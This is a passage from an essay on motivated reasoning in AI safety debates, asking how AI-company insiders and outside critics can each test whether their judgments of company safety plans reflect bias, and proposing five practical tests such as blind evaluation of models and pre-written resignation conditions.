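An insider can follow the same steps. She sets aside her belief that the safety plan is adequate and all her arguments for it. She still knows that auditors and debaters in experiments leaned toward the side they were serving, and that she has shares and friends at the company. These facts are reasons, independent of what she set aside, to think she judges the plan too favourably. Unlike many people who learn of a bias, she also knows which way to correct for it.

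An insider may also have independent reasons to trust her judgment. Vavova says Cohen could have worried less if he had known that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic than Oxford's, so that Harvard students were more likely to follow them uncritically. Similarly, an insider can fairly point out that she has read test results that her critics haven't. But she can't argue that her judgment must be sound because the plan is a good one.

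Vavova gives no formula for how far to revise a belief, since that depends on how strong the influence is and how sure you are that it affected you. The bias among the auditors was modest, which suggests being less confident in the belief rather than abandoning it. Worsnip likewise thinks people should be less confident in a belief when it is convenient, but he doesn't claim they should always give it up.

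Vavova also rejects a stricter rule, under which people must lower their confidence unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. That rule would lead to general scepticism, because nobody can check all their beliefs at once without relying on some of them. A critic who demands that insiders prove they haven't been captured is applying something close to this rule, and probably couldn't satisfy it either.

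### Biases among outsiders

People outside the companies have interests too. The leader of a campaign to pause AI would risk her job, her following and many of her friendships if she decided the companies were handling the danger well. The staff of a nonprofit that raises money by warning of extinction have a reason to believe the warnings. A commentator who has spent ten years calling AI overhyped or predicting disaster has a reputation to protect.

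Academics aren't neutral judges either. Carpenter warned in ProMarket that universities increasingly rely on support from companies and governments. He cited evidence from the economist Luigi Zingales that business interests have had too much influence on economists. Worsnip suspects that some philosophers deny that the questionable causes of a belief matter because this protects their own questionable beliefs.

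The expected-update rule also applies to outsiders. If each year's recruits to a campaign group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% when they join and 70% a year later, the group's leaders should find it as worrying as a company would. The innocent explanations are the same. Recruits might have arrived knowing little about AI and then read the research, or those who became less worried might have left.

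An outsider who believes Anthropic is reckless can also follow Vavova's steps. She sets aside that belief and her arguments for it, and asks what she knows about people in her position. If everyone she respects would think less of her for praising Anthropic, she has an independent reason to suspect that her view of the company is too harsh.

This doesn't make the two sides equally unreliable, or put the truth halfway between them. Senior insiders often have far more money at stake than any campaigner, and their mistakes can lead directly to the release of a dangerous model. Outsiders see less of the evidence, so their mistakes may take longer to correct. A reader who discounts an insider's reassurance because the insider owns shares should discount a campaigner's alarm for similar reasons, but not necessarily by the same amount.

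### Five practical tests

Often the cause of a belief is suspect enough to be worrying, but not enough to justify giving up the belief. Yarandi calls these "gray cases" in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* and argues that they give a person reason to do something about the worry. An insider could do so by taking a test that honest learners and captured people would tend to answer differently.

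Political scientists have long sorted tests of causal claims by how much each could prove. *Social Inquiry and Bayesian Inference* (2022) uses probability to measure how strong a test is likely to be before anyone carries it out. Under Bayes's rule, a test is strong when its result is much more likely under one explanation, capture or learning, than under the other. The ranking here, from strongest to weakest, is a matter of judgment.

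| Rank | Test | Suggests capture | Suggests learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judging models without knowing whose they are | She is stricter when she doesn't know the model is her employer's | She is equally strict either way |
| 2 | Conditions for leaving, written before joining | A condition is met and she stays without a good explanation | She leaves, or had already explained why the condition was wrong |
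| 3 | Reasons later made public | Informed outsiders find them weak | Informed outsiders find them convincing |
| 4 | Views after the stake is gone | Her old doubts return without new evidence | Her view lasts, and she can still defend it |
| 5 | Updates in both directions | Every change of mind favours the company | Some important changes go against it |

Blind judgment ranks first because it changes only the name attached to the evidence. The experiment suggested earlier for government institutes, with planted flaws and random company labels, works this way. Kwak doubted that experiments could isolate motives in regulatory policy, but they are better suited to AI evaluation because an experimenter can change the company name on a transcript, which isn't possible with a bank.

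Even if she doesn't recognise a model's style or go easy on every company, the test can't cover the largest questions. Nobody can ask her whether her company should be building such models at all without her knowing which company it is.

Written conditions are valuable because they predate the pressure. A recruit could list the events that would make her resign and leave a dated copy with someone outside the company. Carlsmith did part of this in the statement he published before joining Anthropic.

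Such conditions are easy to get wrong. "If the company becomes reckless" is too vague to be triggered, and "if the company builds a weapon" may be too extreme to ever matter. A condition can also turn out to be mistaken, as Anthropic argued about its promise to pause. The recruit can therefore write down in advance what evidence would justify changing each condition. A change then looks more like learning if she announces it well before the event that would trigger the condition than if she announces it the week after.

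Publishing reasons later can help when an insider says that confidential evidence changed her mind. She could write down what she saw and why it mattered, give the sealed note to someone independent, and have it released once the information is no longer sensitive. The note's date would show that she hadn't invented the reason afterwards, and outsiders could judge whether the evidence would have persuaded them.

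But the company may never agree to release the evidence, or may release only the flattering part. Even full access may not settle the matter. Kidder and Miller both studied the same troubled warhead designs at Livermore and reached opposite conclusions about nuclear testing. A finding that her reasons are weak is also only as reliable as the outsiders who make it, and they may have fixed views of their own.

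Waiting until someone no longer has a stake is most useful when their opinion then changes back, as the foremen's did after their company returned them to the shop floor. If a researcher sells her shares and leaves the company, and her old doubts soon return even though she has learned nothing new, her earlier confidence looks suspect.

If her confidence lasts, that shows much less. She may have good reasons, or she may have fully adopted her colleagues' view and be reluctant to admit that she spent years on a mistake. She may also stay friends with them after selling her shares. Leaving brings new pressures too, especially if she joins a competitor or a campaign group that would welcome her regrets.

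Looking for updates in both directions ranks last, though it is the easiest test to carry out because it needs only a record of what someone has said over the years. Hubinger's public admission that Anthropic had no plan yet is the kind of inconvenient statement to look for, but it would count as an update only if he had once thought otherwise.

A person can easily pass this test by criticising her employer over small things. If captured researchers do that as often as honest ones, the criticism isn't evidence either way. An honest researcher can also fail the test if the evidence at her company really is good on every point. The expected-update rule applies to the average over everything she might have seen, but her record reflects only what she did see. The test works better if she records her confidence on twenty separate questions when she joins, because evidence that happens to favour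 the company on one question can't explain changes in her confidence on all the others.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence when the tests have different weaknesses. Someone eager to seem fair could publish thoughtful reasons and occasionally criticise her employer while remaining just as biased. She would find it much harder to fake a blind comparison, because she wouldn't know when to be strict.

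Critics could take most of these tests too. A campaigner could write down what a company would have to do before she stopped calling it reckless, and ask a colleague to hold her to it. She could also grade several companies' risk reports with the names removed, and check whether she grades Anthropic's more harshly when she knows whose it is.
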